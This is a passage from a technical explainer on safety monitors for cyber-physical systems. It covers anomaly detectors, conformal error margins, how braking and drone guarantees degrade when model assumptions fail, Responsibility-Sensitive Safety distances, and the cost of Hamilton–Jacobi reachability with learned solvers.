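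For some machines, even simulation can't supply a representative set of failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot whose only task was to put a square on a peg. It sometimes failed to pick the square up, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted in one of several ways. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others.

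### Learning what normal looks like

A monitor can avoid this difficulty by learning only from runs that went well. For example, it can use the residual test from the previous section, with forecasts from a trained network instead of the equations. Learning the prediction from data does not remove the test's limits. *Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2020) proved that, for linear systems without noise, model-based and data-driven detectors have the same fundamental limits if the data are informative enough.

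The other common method is reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Training it on normal data makes it good at rebuilding normal patterns and usually bad at rebuilding others.

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same pipe normally agree. A simple autoencoder could compress the two readings to their average and output that average twice. Readings of 60 °C and 60 °C come back unchanged, so the error is zero. Readings of 60 °C and 66 °C come back as 63 °C and 63 °C, a mean squared error of 9, which may set off the alarm. If the pipe overheats and both sensors read 90 °C, the error is zero again. This monitor detects disagreement between the sensors but misses the overheating. A larger network trained on more signals might catch it, but its training objective doesn't require it to.

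The threshold usually comes from the training data too. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the errors on normal training data, so about 5% of normal windows will have errors above it even if operation looks exactly like training.

The method can work well when unusual behavior is also dangerous, as when a machine wears out. Wen and Chen trained a small autoencoder on 512 windows of healthy operation from simulated jet engines, then tested it on engines not used in training. It flagged 82% of the windows from the last 30 operating cycles before failure, and 78% of its alarms were correct. The stored network took up less than 14 kilobytes. Results were much worse on recordings of industrial pumps, where the best method they tested gave a faulty recording a higher anomaly score than a normal one about 69%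 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In some systems, most of the unusual events may be harmless. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, had spacecraft engineers annotate data from two missions. Of 844 events, about 150 were anomalies and about 690 were rare but planned or expected, such as manoeuvres, calibrations and resets. A reset is an anomaly only if nobody commanded it, which a monitor that reads only the sensors cannot determine. On one of the missions, none of the benchmarked algorithms accurately distinguished the 9 real anomalies in the test data from the planned events.

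Noise also causes false alarms. On six channels from the other mission, a forecasting monitor detected 89% of the annotated events, but only 15% of its detections were correct, even with planned events counted as correct. Discarding the weaker detections raised the share of correct detections to 99.9% but cut the share of events detected to 42%.

Xu and colleagues met the same problem with robots that work from camera images. Their monitors use what the robot sees, and sometimes what it plans to do, to score how unfamiliar the situation is. One version uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy its output on successful runs. The copy tends to be poor for inputs unlike those in training, so the score is the difference between the two outputs. But a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. In one test, a robot trained to clean up spills with only white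 and grey towels could still do so with a green one.

### Forecasters trained on other data

A model of normal behaviour needs clean data from the particular machine, and new data when the machine changes. Pretrained forecasters might make collecting this data unnecessary. Google trained one such network, TimesFM, on a very large collection of time series from many fields, and it can forecast a new series from its recent values alone.

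*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) applied a pretrained forecasting model, without further training, to 51 signals from a water-treatment plant. The forecast error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell to almost zero in between. For example, if a level sensor sticks at 500 mm, the first few stuck readings differ from the forecast. But the model forecasts from the last 100 readings, so once all of them are 500 mm, it predicts 500 mm. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, was close to zero even with the threshold that gave the best result on the test data.

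Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal representations to a standard outlier detector. This achieved an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.83 for principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler form of reconstruction. PCA fits one fixed description of normal operation to a week of data, so an abnormal state still counts as abnormal however long it lasts. An earlier study with a different pretrained network had reported good results across many data sets, and they could not determine why their results differed.

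The jet-engine test supports the same conclusion. A pretrained network that reconstructs signals flagged 8% of the windows close to failure, against 82% for the small autoencoder. The pretrained network was about 10,000 times as large and took 13.4 milliseconds per window instead of 0.3. Adapting it to the engines might have helped, but Wen and Chen did not do this.

*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for normal operation. It uses TimesFM to forecast the next reading, estimates the covariance of the forecast errors from a short stretch of clean data, and applies the chi-squared threshold described in the previous section. On a simulated mass and spring, this method had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A conventional observer with the correct equations had a rate of 2.8%, although its threshold was meant to give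 0.5%.

On a simulated power grid with 14 nodes, the TimesFM monitor's false-alarm rate was slightly higher than intended. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the short stretch of clean data. They used 200 readings to estimate the covariance matrix of the grid's 34 sensor signals, which has 595 distinct entries.

A low false-alarm rate is weak evidence on its own, because a forecaster that follows every signal closely raises few alarms whether or not something is wrong. The design of Anand and colleagues partly remedies this by keeping a reading out of the data for the next forecast if it sets off an alarm. This stops the forecaster from adapting to a persistent fault, provided the first abnormal readings set off the alarm.

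### Deriving an error margin

None of these designs bounds how often the monitor will be wrong. When a classifier outputs 0.9, a hazard may follow in far fewer than nine out of ten cases. Conformal prediction adds a statistically valid error margin to any predictor, using runs held out from its training.

The natural quantity for a safety monitor to predict is the STL robustness value, the margin by which a run will satisfy or break its specification. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to forecast the rest of the run, then calculates the robustness value of the forecast.

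Take the simplest rule for a car, G (gap > 0), which forbids touching the vehicle ahead. The robustness value is then the smallest gap during the run. Set aside 99 runs and, for each of them, calculate

score = predicted smallest gap − actual smallest gap.

A score of +3 m means the prediction was 3 m too optimistic. C is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

Now a new run starts. Its score is still unknown, because the run isn't over. But if all 100 runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and in that case it is no larger than C. Therefore

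P(predicted − actual ≤ C) ≥ 95%,

which is the same as

P(actual ≥ predicted − C) ≥ 95%.

Suppose C is 4 m. If the predictor forecasts a smallest gap of 6 m, the lower bound is 6 − 4 = 2 m, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the forecast is 3 m, the lower bound is −1 m. The monitor can't rule out a collision at this level of confidence, so it raises an alarm, even though the predictor forecasts no collision.

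For k held-out runs and an error level δ, C is the pth smallest score, with

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If p is larger than k, the margin is infinite, as Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, point out, and the monitor would always raise an alarm. An error level of 5% therefore takes at least 19 held-out runs, and 1% takes at least 99.

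The bound holds regardless of how good the predictor is. A bad predictor produces large scores and a large C, so the monitor raises many unnecessary alarms.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 held-out runs and δ = 5%, the score was within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared was safe. In a second test, a simulated car had to stay near the centre of its lane through a long bend. The score was within the margin in 95 of 100 runs with each of two controllers, but with one controller the monitor cleared a run that then broke the rule.

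They also tried putting a margin around the predicted state at every future step and then taking the worst case. This is more informative because it can show which part of a specification is at risk. However, keeping the total error at 5% over 200 steps limits the error at each step to 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 held-out runs. They had enough runs for the aircraft but had set aside only 200 for the car. The worst-case bounds for the aircraft were also more cautious than those from the single margin.

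In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) train a network to predict a low and a high quantile of the robustness value directly from the current state, without forecasting the run. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, training penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows the interval between the two quantiles. If the whole interval is above zero, the monitor predicts that the run will satisfy the specification. If the whole interval is below zero, it predicts a violation, and if the interval contains zero, the outcome is uncertain.

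The direct approach is fast and tailored to one specification, but a new specification generally requires training a new network. If the network instead forecasts the whole run, engineers can keep it and only need to recalculate the margin.

### What the 95% covers

The guarantee holds on average over runs, and only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It no longer holds, for example, when the held-out runs come from a simulator but the monitor operates on a real road. Zhao and colleagues address this problem with a larger margin.

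Even when this assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the monitor misses a hazard in at most 5% of all runs, not in at most 5% of hazardous runs. If the monitor clears a run that then breaks the rule, the prediction was above C and the actual value was zero or less, so the score was above C, which can happen in at most 5% of all runs. If only 1% of runs are hazardous, a monitor could miss every one of them without violating the guarantee. If one run in 10,000 is hazardous and the designers want to guarantee that the monitor misses at most 1% of hazards, they need δ to be one in a million, which takes 999,999 held-out runs.

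The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out runs, and Lindemann and colleagues stress that it does not apply to each particular set. With 99 runs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 95%, so an unlucky set could leave it nearer 90%. With the 5,680 runs for the F-16, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

A monitor's predictions can be accurate overall but poor in rare situations. Suppose a car goes straight on at a junction in 95% of runs and turns left in 5%. A margin that is always large enough for going straight and never large enough for turning left still works in 95% of runs. To avoid this, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, calculate a separate interval for each type of manoeuvre. A generative network produces many possible futures, a classifier sorts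 them by manoeuvre, and held-out runs of each type set the margin for that type. The method therefore needs enough held-out runs of every type, including the rare ones.

The derivation above covers only one prediction, but a monitor usually makes many during a run, and each could be wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple but cautious solution for monitors that score how likely a robot is to fail. The method sets the threshold using the highest score from each held-out run. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of those maxima, and a new run of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it.

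In that method, the held-out runs are all successful, as they are for the robot monitors that Xu and colleagues built, whose threshold varies over the course of the task. The method therefore limits false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet this bound.

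## What is left of a proof when the model is wrong?

The reachable sets, barrier certificates and conformal margins described so far all come with proofs. Each proof is about a mathematical object, such as an equation of motion or a collection of runs drawn from one distribution, and it takes a further step to reach a real car. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this step as an implication:

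the model has the property, and the assumptions hold ⇒ the system in operation has the property.

The assumptions connect the model to the world. In the earlier braking example, the property is that a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in time if the alarm sounds 35 m from the obstacle. The assumptions are that the brakes take hold within 0.5 s and then slow the car at 8 m/s² or more, and that the speed and distance readings are right. Guarantees for learned monitors also consist of a property that holds under assumptions. Li and colleagues give the example of conformal prediction, which assumes that data from operation follow the same distribution as the stored data.

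If the road is wet and allows braking at only 5 m/s², the implication is still true, but one of its conditions is false, so nothing follows about this car on this road. The car won't necessarily crash, since the obstacle might be a cyclist who moves out of the way. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) conclude only that a collision is possible when the real behaviour departs from the model, because the proof no longer rules it out.

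The wording of an assumption also affects when a proof applies. The braking proof needs only "at least 8 m/s²", so it still covers a car with better brakes. If an engineer wrote "exactly 8 m/s²" instead, the assumption would be false almost every day, with no benefit in return.

Lee (2015) argues in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is stable or safe, is really a statement about a model. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. The distinction rarely matters for digital circuits, because a chip can carry out the same logical function billions of times a second for years without an error. It matters more for brakes and tyres, which match their equations far less closely.

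The implication also doesn't show how much harm a broken assumption does. That depends on how an error in the model affects the outcome, which engineers can often calculate.

### Braking on a worse road

At 5 m/s², the car needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 50 m to stop. The monitor still assumes 8 m/s² and sounds the alarm at 35 m. The car covers 10 m before the brakes take hold, which leaves 25 m for braking, so

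impact speed² = 20² − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150,

and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The same calculation for other surfaces gives:

| Actual deceleration | Stopping distance | Impact speed after an alarm at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35.0 m | 0 |
| 7.9 m/s² | 35.3 m | 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) |
| 7.5 m/s² | 36.7 m | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) |
| 5 m/s² | 50.0 m | 12.2 m/s (44 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 210 m | 18.7 m/s (67 km/h) |

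If the brakes are just over 1% weaker than assumed, the car needs an extra 30 cm to stop and hits the obstacle at jogging speed, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. The impact speed is just as sensitive to the delay. If the brakes deliver the full 8 m/s² but take hold after 1 s instead of 0.5 s, the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s.

### Errors that grow along a prediction

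A monitor that runs a model forward has a further problem, because each step of the prediction starts from the result of the one before. Let z be the distance between the predicted state and the actual state. The model's equation is wrong by up to d, which adds up to d to z every second. The model is also working from the wrong state, which adds up to L × z more. The growth rate L, or Lipschitz constant, limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. So z grows at a rate of at most Lz + d, and if the prediction starts from the correct state,

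z(t) ≤ (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

*Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (2018) proves this in a few lines. If a model's velocities are wrong by up to 0.1 m/s and L = 1 per second, the position error can reach 0.17 m after 1 s, 0.64 m after 2 s and 14.7 m after 5 s.

This is in tension with the earlier requirement that the prediction horizon be long enough to leave time for a response. At the 1.75 s that the braking car needs, the error is at most 0.48 m, which a designer can allow for. At 5 s the prediction may be useless. Improving the model enough to halve d also halves the error at any given moment, but it extends the usable horizon by only about 0.7 s.

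An error z₀ in the starting state adds a further z₀e^(Lt), so a sensor error of 5 cm can grow to 7.4 m in 5 s. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps this growth small by applying the formula only between one sensor sample and the next. With a sample every 0.1 s, the model error in the example adds only about 1 cm before the next sample arrives. This helps in estimating the current state but not in predicting the state 5 s ahead, because the readings that would correct the prediction don't exist yet.

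The formula gives the worst-case error, and some systems never come near it. Suppose a state x changes at the rate x, so it moves away from zero like a toppling pole, and the model omits a constant push of 0.1. The error after 5 s then reaches the bound of 14.7. If x instead changes at the rate −x, so it returns to zero like a door with a spring, the same omission causes an error of just under 0.1, however long the prediction runs. L is 1 in both cases, so the bound is the same. A monitor that relied on this bound for the door would raise needless alarms.

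*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) derives the same bound for a learned model, with L taken from the learned equation. Engineers can find L by analysing that equation. It is harder to determine d, the largest gap between the learned equation and the true one, because d has to hold wherever the real system goes, including where nobody collected data.

### A small drift in a probability bound

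The weaker condition for barrier certificates, which lets B rise slightly at each step, can also be used to calculate how much an unintended drift weakens the guarantee. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) proves that if B rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of harm within N steps is at most B + cN. With B = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the bound after 100 steps is 0.11 instead of 0.01. It reaches 1, and becomes useless, after 990 steps, which is 99 seconds for a monitor that takes ten steps a second.

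In the example of the drone near the wall, a small error in the model makes the guarantee false but leaves the drone fairly safe. The certificate assumed a gust probability of 0.3 per second and, at 5 m, guaranteed a 98.6% chance of never touching the wall. If the real gust probability is 0.35, the true chance is 95.5%. Repairing the guarantee with the formula gives a very loose bound. B now rises by up to 0.041 per second, with the largest rise at 1 m from the wall, so the bound on the probability of a collision within N seconds is 0.014 + 0.041N. This bound passes 1 after 25 seconds, while the true probability of ever hitting the wall is 4.5%.

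### Designing for an error of limited size

Lee doubts that replacing a wrong model with a more detailed one always helps, because the extra detail adds parameters that nobody knows well, and a simple model may predict just as accurately. The usual alternative is to keep the simple model and design for the largest error it could have.

In the braking example, the designer might assume only that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². The stopping distance is then 10 + 50 = 60 m, so the alarm moves out to that distance. On the road that allows 5 m/s², the car now stops with 10 m to spare.

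The drawback is that the alarm comes 25 m, or 1.25 s, too early on a dry road. A driver on that road who plans to begin braking 55 m from the obstacle and stop 5 m short of it needs 4 m/s², half of what the car can do, but gets a false alarm every time. If the monitor brakes instead of warning, it takes over from a driver who would have stopped safely.

The same approach works for the drone. If the designer allows for any gust probability up to 0.35, the function (7/13)^d, where d is again the distance to the wall, is a valid certificate for all of them. With an acceptable risk of 5%, the alarm goes off at 4 m from the wall instead of 3 m. On a calmer day, when gusts have probability 0.3, the risk at 4 m is 3.4% and the alarm is unnecessary. A designer who wanted to allow for a probability of 0.5 would find no certificate, because at that probability the drone is certain to hit the wall eventually.

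Certificates of this kind are called *distributionally robust*. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) constructs certificates that hold for every disturbance distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. In its experiments, controllers designed this way met their safety requirement significantly more often in operation, even when the designers had little data about the disturbances. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) covers the related case in which the designer may also have missed some disturbances altogether. In both methods, the designer must choose how much to trust the assumed distribution.

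### A truck that braked late

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tried the remedy on a full-size truck without a trailer. A safety filter let the cruise controller's commands through unless they would bring the truck too close to the vehicle ahead. The researchers proved that the filter always keeps the required distance in a model where the truck accelerates and brakes exactly as commanded. The filter also kept that distance in simulation.

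On the test track, the vehicle ahead braked hard from 16 m/s, and the truck consistently failed to keep the required distance. The recordings showed that the truck's actual deceleration lagged behind the command, and the difference reached about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s² instead of modeling the engine and brakes in detail, and changed the filter so that it braked earlier and harder.

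They then tested nine settings of the new filter, with three runs each. The truck kept the required distance in five of them. With these five settings, it followed 4.3 to 25.4 m farther back than the intended 25 m before the braking began, so even the smallest increase made the gap 17% longer.

The theorem for the new filter is weaker than the theorem for the old one. It guarantees only that the truck never falls short of the required distance by more than a certain amount. In the setting that Alan and colleagues feature most, this amount is 4.38 m. The required distance when both vehicles have stopped is only 2 m, so the theorem does not rule out a collision. In another successful setting, it allows a shortfall of 202.5 m. The evidence that the truck with the new filter keeps its distance therefore comes from the track, where it was tested against one recorded braking manoeuvre, the same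 one that was used to set the disturbance figure.

### The price on public roads

On a public road, the safe distance depends on two cars. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, calculates it as

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the longest time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or more, while the front car brakes at b_f or less. The assumptions about the two cars point in opposite directions: weak brakes are dangerous in the rear car and strong brakes in the front one.

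Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how this rule copes with real roads, in a project that Intel, then Mobileye's owner, supported. They calculated the distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the results are:

| Braking of the rear car | Required distance |
|---|---|
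| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |

A single margin for all conditions would have to be the largest of these. No one would accept a car that stays 700 m behind the next one on a summer day, and other drivers would constantly fill the gap.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry pavement or icy hills, each with its own limits, proof and following distance. The car then needs a long following distance only in an icy domain. This moves the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right domain, and they point out that separate domains are useful only if the car can tell them apart. It might have to test its brakes from time to time to find out how well they work.

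*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)*, an introduction to the logic of these rules, adds another kind of margin. Its version of the formula assumes the rear car brakes only as hard as is comfortable, rather than as hard as it can, which leaves emergency braking in reserve in case an assumption is wrong.

### Who supplies the bound

Someone has to choose the figure of 4 m/s², or 4.5 for the truck, because no theorem can supply it. Many of the relevant facts are outside the designer's control. For the front car, Koopman and colleagues list better tyres fitted after purchase, upgraded brakes and the strength of the driver's leg. They object to picking a "worst case" that is true only most of the time, because the number looks certain and hides the remaining risk. Li and colleagues similarly object that fixed bounds in general don't show how likely the system is to stay within them.

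Measurement gives at least a partial answer. If 300 independent test stops all decelerate at 4 m/s² or more, an engineer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of such stops would fall short. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million stops without a failure. Both limits apply only to stops under conditions like those in the test, so 300 stops in July are weak evidence about braking in January.

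In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to barrier certificates. They calculate a certificate from recorded disturbances, because one for an assumed distribution can fail when the assumption is wrong, and one for every conceivable disturbance is often too cautious or impossible to find. The guarantee is that, with a confidence of, say, 99% that the recordings were not misleading, the probability of staying safe over a limited time is at least some stated value. They still assume that the equations of motion are known and that each disturbance in operation is drawn independently from the distribution behind the recordings. Gusts that come in clusters would violate the independence assumption.

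Regulators also set bounds through their test conditions. The US rule for automatic emergency braking (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*) requires a car to avoid touching a stopped vehicle at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver. The tests take place with warm brakes, without rain or fog, on dry, nearly level pavement. The pavement's peak friction coefficient is 1.02, which allows a deceleration of about 10 m/s². The rule also limits false alarms. When the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used in roadworks, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking.

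Passing the tests shows that a car's system works on a good road, but not what braking force the system assumes on a wet one. If a system adjusts itself so that it no longer meets the requirements, it must show the driver a warning light, which it can do only if it has recognised the change. The rule is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the road safety regulator proposed in November 2026 to move this to September 2031, on the grounds that the technology had progressed less than expected.

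### Outside the bound

The monitor that allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s² gives no guarantee on ice. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the alarm at 60 m still leads to an impact at 17.3 m/s, compared with 18.7 m/s for the original alarm at 35 m. The earlier alarm causes false alarms on dry roads, but here it reduces the impact speed by only 1.4 m/s.

Koopman and colleagues collected events that break the assumptions of RSS, some of them from videos of real incidents. In one, a car ahead slides backwards down an icy hill. In another, a boulder falls on the road and stops the front car faster than any brakes could. In a third, a lorry spills a load of slime eels and makes the road slippery. More ordinary cases include brakes that fade from heat and a car that cuts in too close. A bigger margin would cover some of these, but would make the car even more cautious the rest of the time. For conditions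 outside all of the car's operating domains, they recommend a defensive mode in which the car does what it can to stay safe, usually by stopping.

Sometimes the formula is wrong even when the numbers put into it are right. Koopman and colleagues found that the original RSS distance formula compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Their stopping distances are 51.6 m and 50 m, so the formula (with no acceleration during the response time) requires a gap of 1.6 m. But the rear car gains 3 m on the front car before it starts braking, so they collide. Koopman and colleagues added a condition for such cases.

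Some guarantees weaken gradually instead of ending at a fixed limit. For the simplest version of the truck's filter, the shortfall the theorem allows grows with the square of the disturbance. If the real difference between commanded and actual braking were 9 m/s² instead of 4.5, the allowed shortfall would be four times as large. An engineer can therefore calculate how much protection is left, but this version leaves little because its shortfalls start at 40 m.

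The kind of error determines how much a fallback controller can still do outside the bound. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can fully make up for a bad command, because the monitor can discard the command before it reaches the actuators. A deviation in the physics, however, shows up in the sensor readings only after it has had an effect. They prove that the fallback would keep the system safe if it stepped in at the moment the deviation began. A monitor that checks its own model can shorten the delay, but a car on ice will already have travelled some distance with less grip than the proof required.

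## Why is a guarantee harder to keep as the system grows more complex?

As a system grows more complex, a guarantee takes more computation and depends on more simplifications and on assumptions that nobody can check by calculation. The braking car has two state variables, its speed and its distance from the obstacle, so one short formula can describe its recoverable states. A standard model of a four-rotor drone has 13: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation rate. A self-driving car also has to recognise pedestrians, a task that no equation of motion describes.

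### A grid with a trillion cells

When no formula is available, engineers can calculate the recoverable states numerically. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, models safety as a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest safety margin over time and a disturbance minimizes it. Each state gets a value V, the smallest margin that results when both act optimally. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe up to the time horizon; otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure.

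The calculation starts at the end of the horizon, where V is simply the current margin m(x), and works backwards. In the step-by-step form that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use,

V(x, k) = min { m(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k + 1) },

where u is the command, w the disturbance, f the model and k the time step.

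Conventional solvers lay a grid over the state space and store V at every point. With 100 points per dimension, two state variables need 10,000 points and three need a million. Six need 10¹², and storing V then takes four terabytes at four bytes per point. The drone would need 10²⁶ points.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five dimensions. Attempts at seven dimensions used a very coarse grid and quickly accumulated numerical errors. Methods based on simple shapes can handle much larger linear systems, but for nonlinear systems they often rely on linear approximations, which can make the unsafe set far too large.

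Better hardware has since made small problems much faster to solve. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a three-dimensional aircraft problem with 51 points per dimension in 9 ms on one workstation graphics card, and a four-dimensional problem with 31 points per dimension in 16 ms. At that speed, a car could recalculate its safe set whenever its estimate of the road's friction changed.

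With 51 points per dimension, the four-dimensional problem takes 0.22 s to solve, nearly seven times the interval between updates of a 30 Hz controller. Adding two dimensions to the 31-point grid would multiply the number of cells by 961, so a solution would take about 15 s even if each cell took no longer to compute. The 31-point grid is also coarse, since points spread over 100 m would be more than 3 m apart. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they recommend other methods above four.

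### What a learned solution gives up

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. The correct values of V aren't available to train on, so training measures how badly the network violates the equation for V at random states and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Bansal and Tomlin used DeepReach to solve a nine-dimensional problem in 20 hours and a ten-dimensional one in 25. They also acknowledged that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes a theoretical guarantee difficult.

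Of these errors, only a V that is too high can lead the monitor to treat an unsafe state as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally. In their tests, DeepReach marked 0.22% of unsafe states as safe in a three-dimensional problem and 1.23% in a six-dimensional one. They had no exact solution to compare with for their 9- and 13-dimensional problems.

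Their own method trains the network to keep V slightly too low, by a margin ε, which reduced the six-dimensional figure to 0.06%. Collisions in simulation were still much more common than that. Every run started from a state that is safe according to the exact solution, and a learned opponent tried to cause a crash. In six dimensions, 16% of runs ended in a collision without a safety filter, 9.8% with DeepReach's filter and 7.8% with theirs.

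The margin also covers some model error. Givens and colleagues prove that if the network met its training condition everywhere, its safe set would remain valid for model errors up to ε. When they made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed level until the speed error was about as large as ε, then rose. But no finite number of samples can confirm that the network meets the condition everywhere.

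Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, separate the part of the error that they can prove away from the part that they can't. Their scheme converges to the true V as its steps in time and space shrink, provided that every calculation is exact. A network adds its own error. If its fit is off by at most δ at any state and its choice of command costs at most e, the resulting error at each time step is eventually at most

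(e + 2βδ) / (1 − β)²,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the step sizes. At β = 0.5 this is 4e + 4δ, and at β = 0.9 it is 100e + 180δ. Making the space step smaller while keeping the time step fixed pushes β towards 1, so the refinement that brings the exact scheme closer to the truth also loosens the bound on the network's error.

Engineers can replace the lost proof with a statistical check. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the set that the network calls safe and simulate a run from each. If no run fails, they can conclude that at most a share ε of the set is unsafe (ε here is a share of states, not a margin), with confidence 1 − β, as long as

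(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes 2,292 runs. A longer version of the formula allows some failures. In an example with three cars and nine state variables, accepting a few failures raised the certified share of the state space from 56% to 81%, while the share of the certified states guaranteed to be safe fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

This guarantee applies to states drawn at random from the set. But a monitor that intervenes as late as possible lets the system reach the edge of the set, where a small error in V can make the monitor classify an unsafe state as safe. The guarantee also covers only the model, because the runs are simulations.

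Learned solvers are improving quickly. Feng, Sahin and colleagues applied the same kind of check, with ε = 1%, to a 13-dimensional drone that had to fly through a gate. No part of the safe sets learned by two earlier methods passed. Their method classified 3.73% of the state space as safe, and 3.65% of the state space passed. Most random starting states cannot be kept safe because gravity soon makes the drone break a speed limit. In an 80-dimensional test problem whose structure makes the exact answer known, the false-positive rate was about 2.1%.

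### Leaving variables out

A smaller model is easier to solve, and dropping variables does not always make it less accurate. Two aircraft flying at the same height have six state variables, two for each aircraft's position and one for its heading. Whether they collide depends only on their relative position and relative heading, so three variables are enough.

Analysing vehicles in pairs does not guarantee safety when there are three. The full problem has nine variables, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹⁸ cells. Analysing each pair separately takes only three grids of a million cells each, but a vehicle that swerves to avoid a pursuer may hit the third vehicle, which the analysis of that pair leaves out. Each pairwise result was correct for its own two-vehicle model, yet Bansal and Tomlin found starting positions that were safe according to all of them and from which the pursuer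 could force the other two vehicles to collide.

Missing variables cause a different problem when the model's probabilities come from data. Suppose vehicles wait beside a runway, and half of them have permission to cross. Those with permission start crossing in the next step with probability 0.9, the others with probability 0.1. A model that records only the vehicle's position will learn a probability of 0.5. For a vehicle that has already waited one step, the correct figure is

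0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

because a vehicle that waits probably has no permission. The model still predicts 0.5.

More data makes this worse in one respect, because the estimate becomes more precise but not more correct. The usual proof that learned probabilities converge to the true ones assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the next step. If the state omits the permission variable, that assumption fails and there is no single true probability to converge to. Skurka and colleagues, who learn models of this kind, also ran tests with state variables missing.

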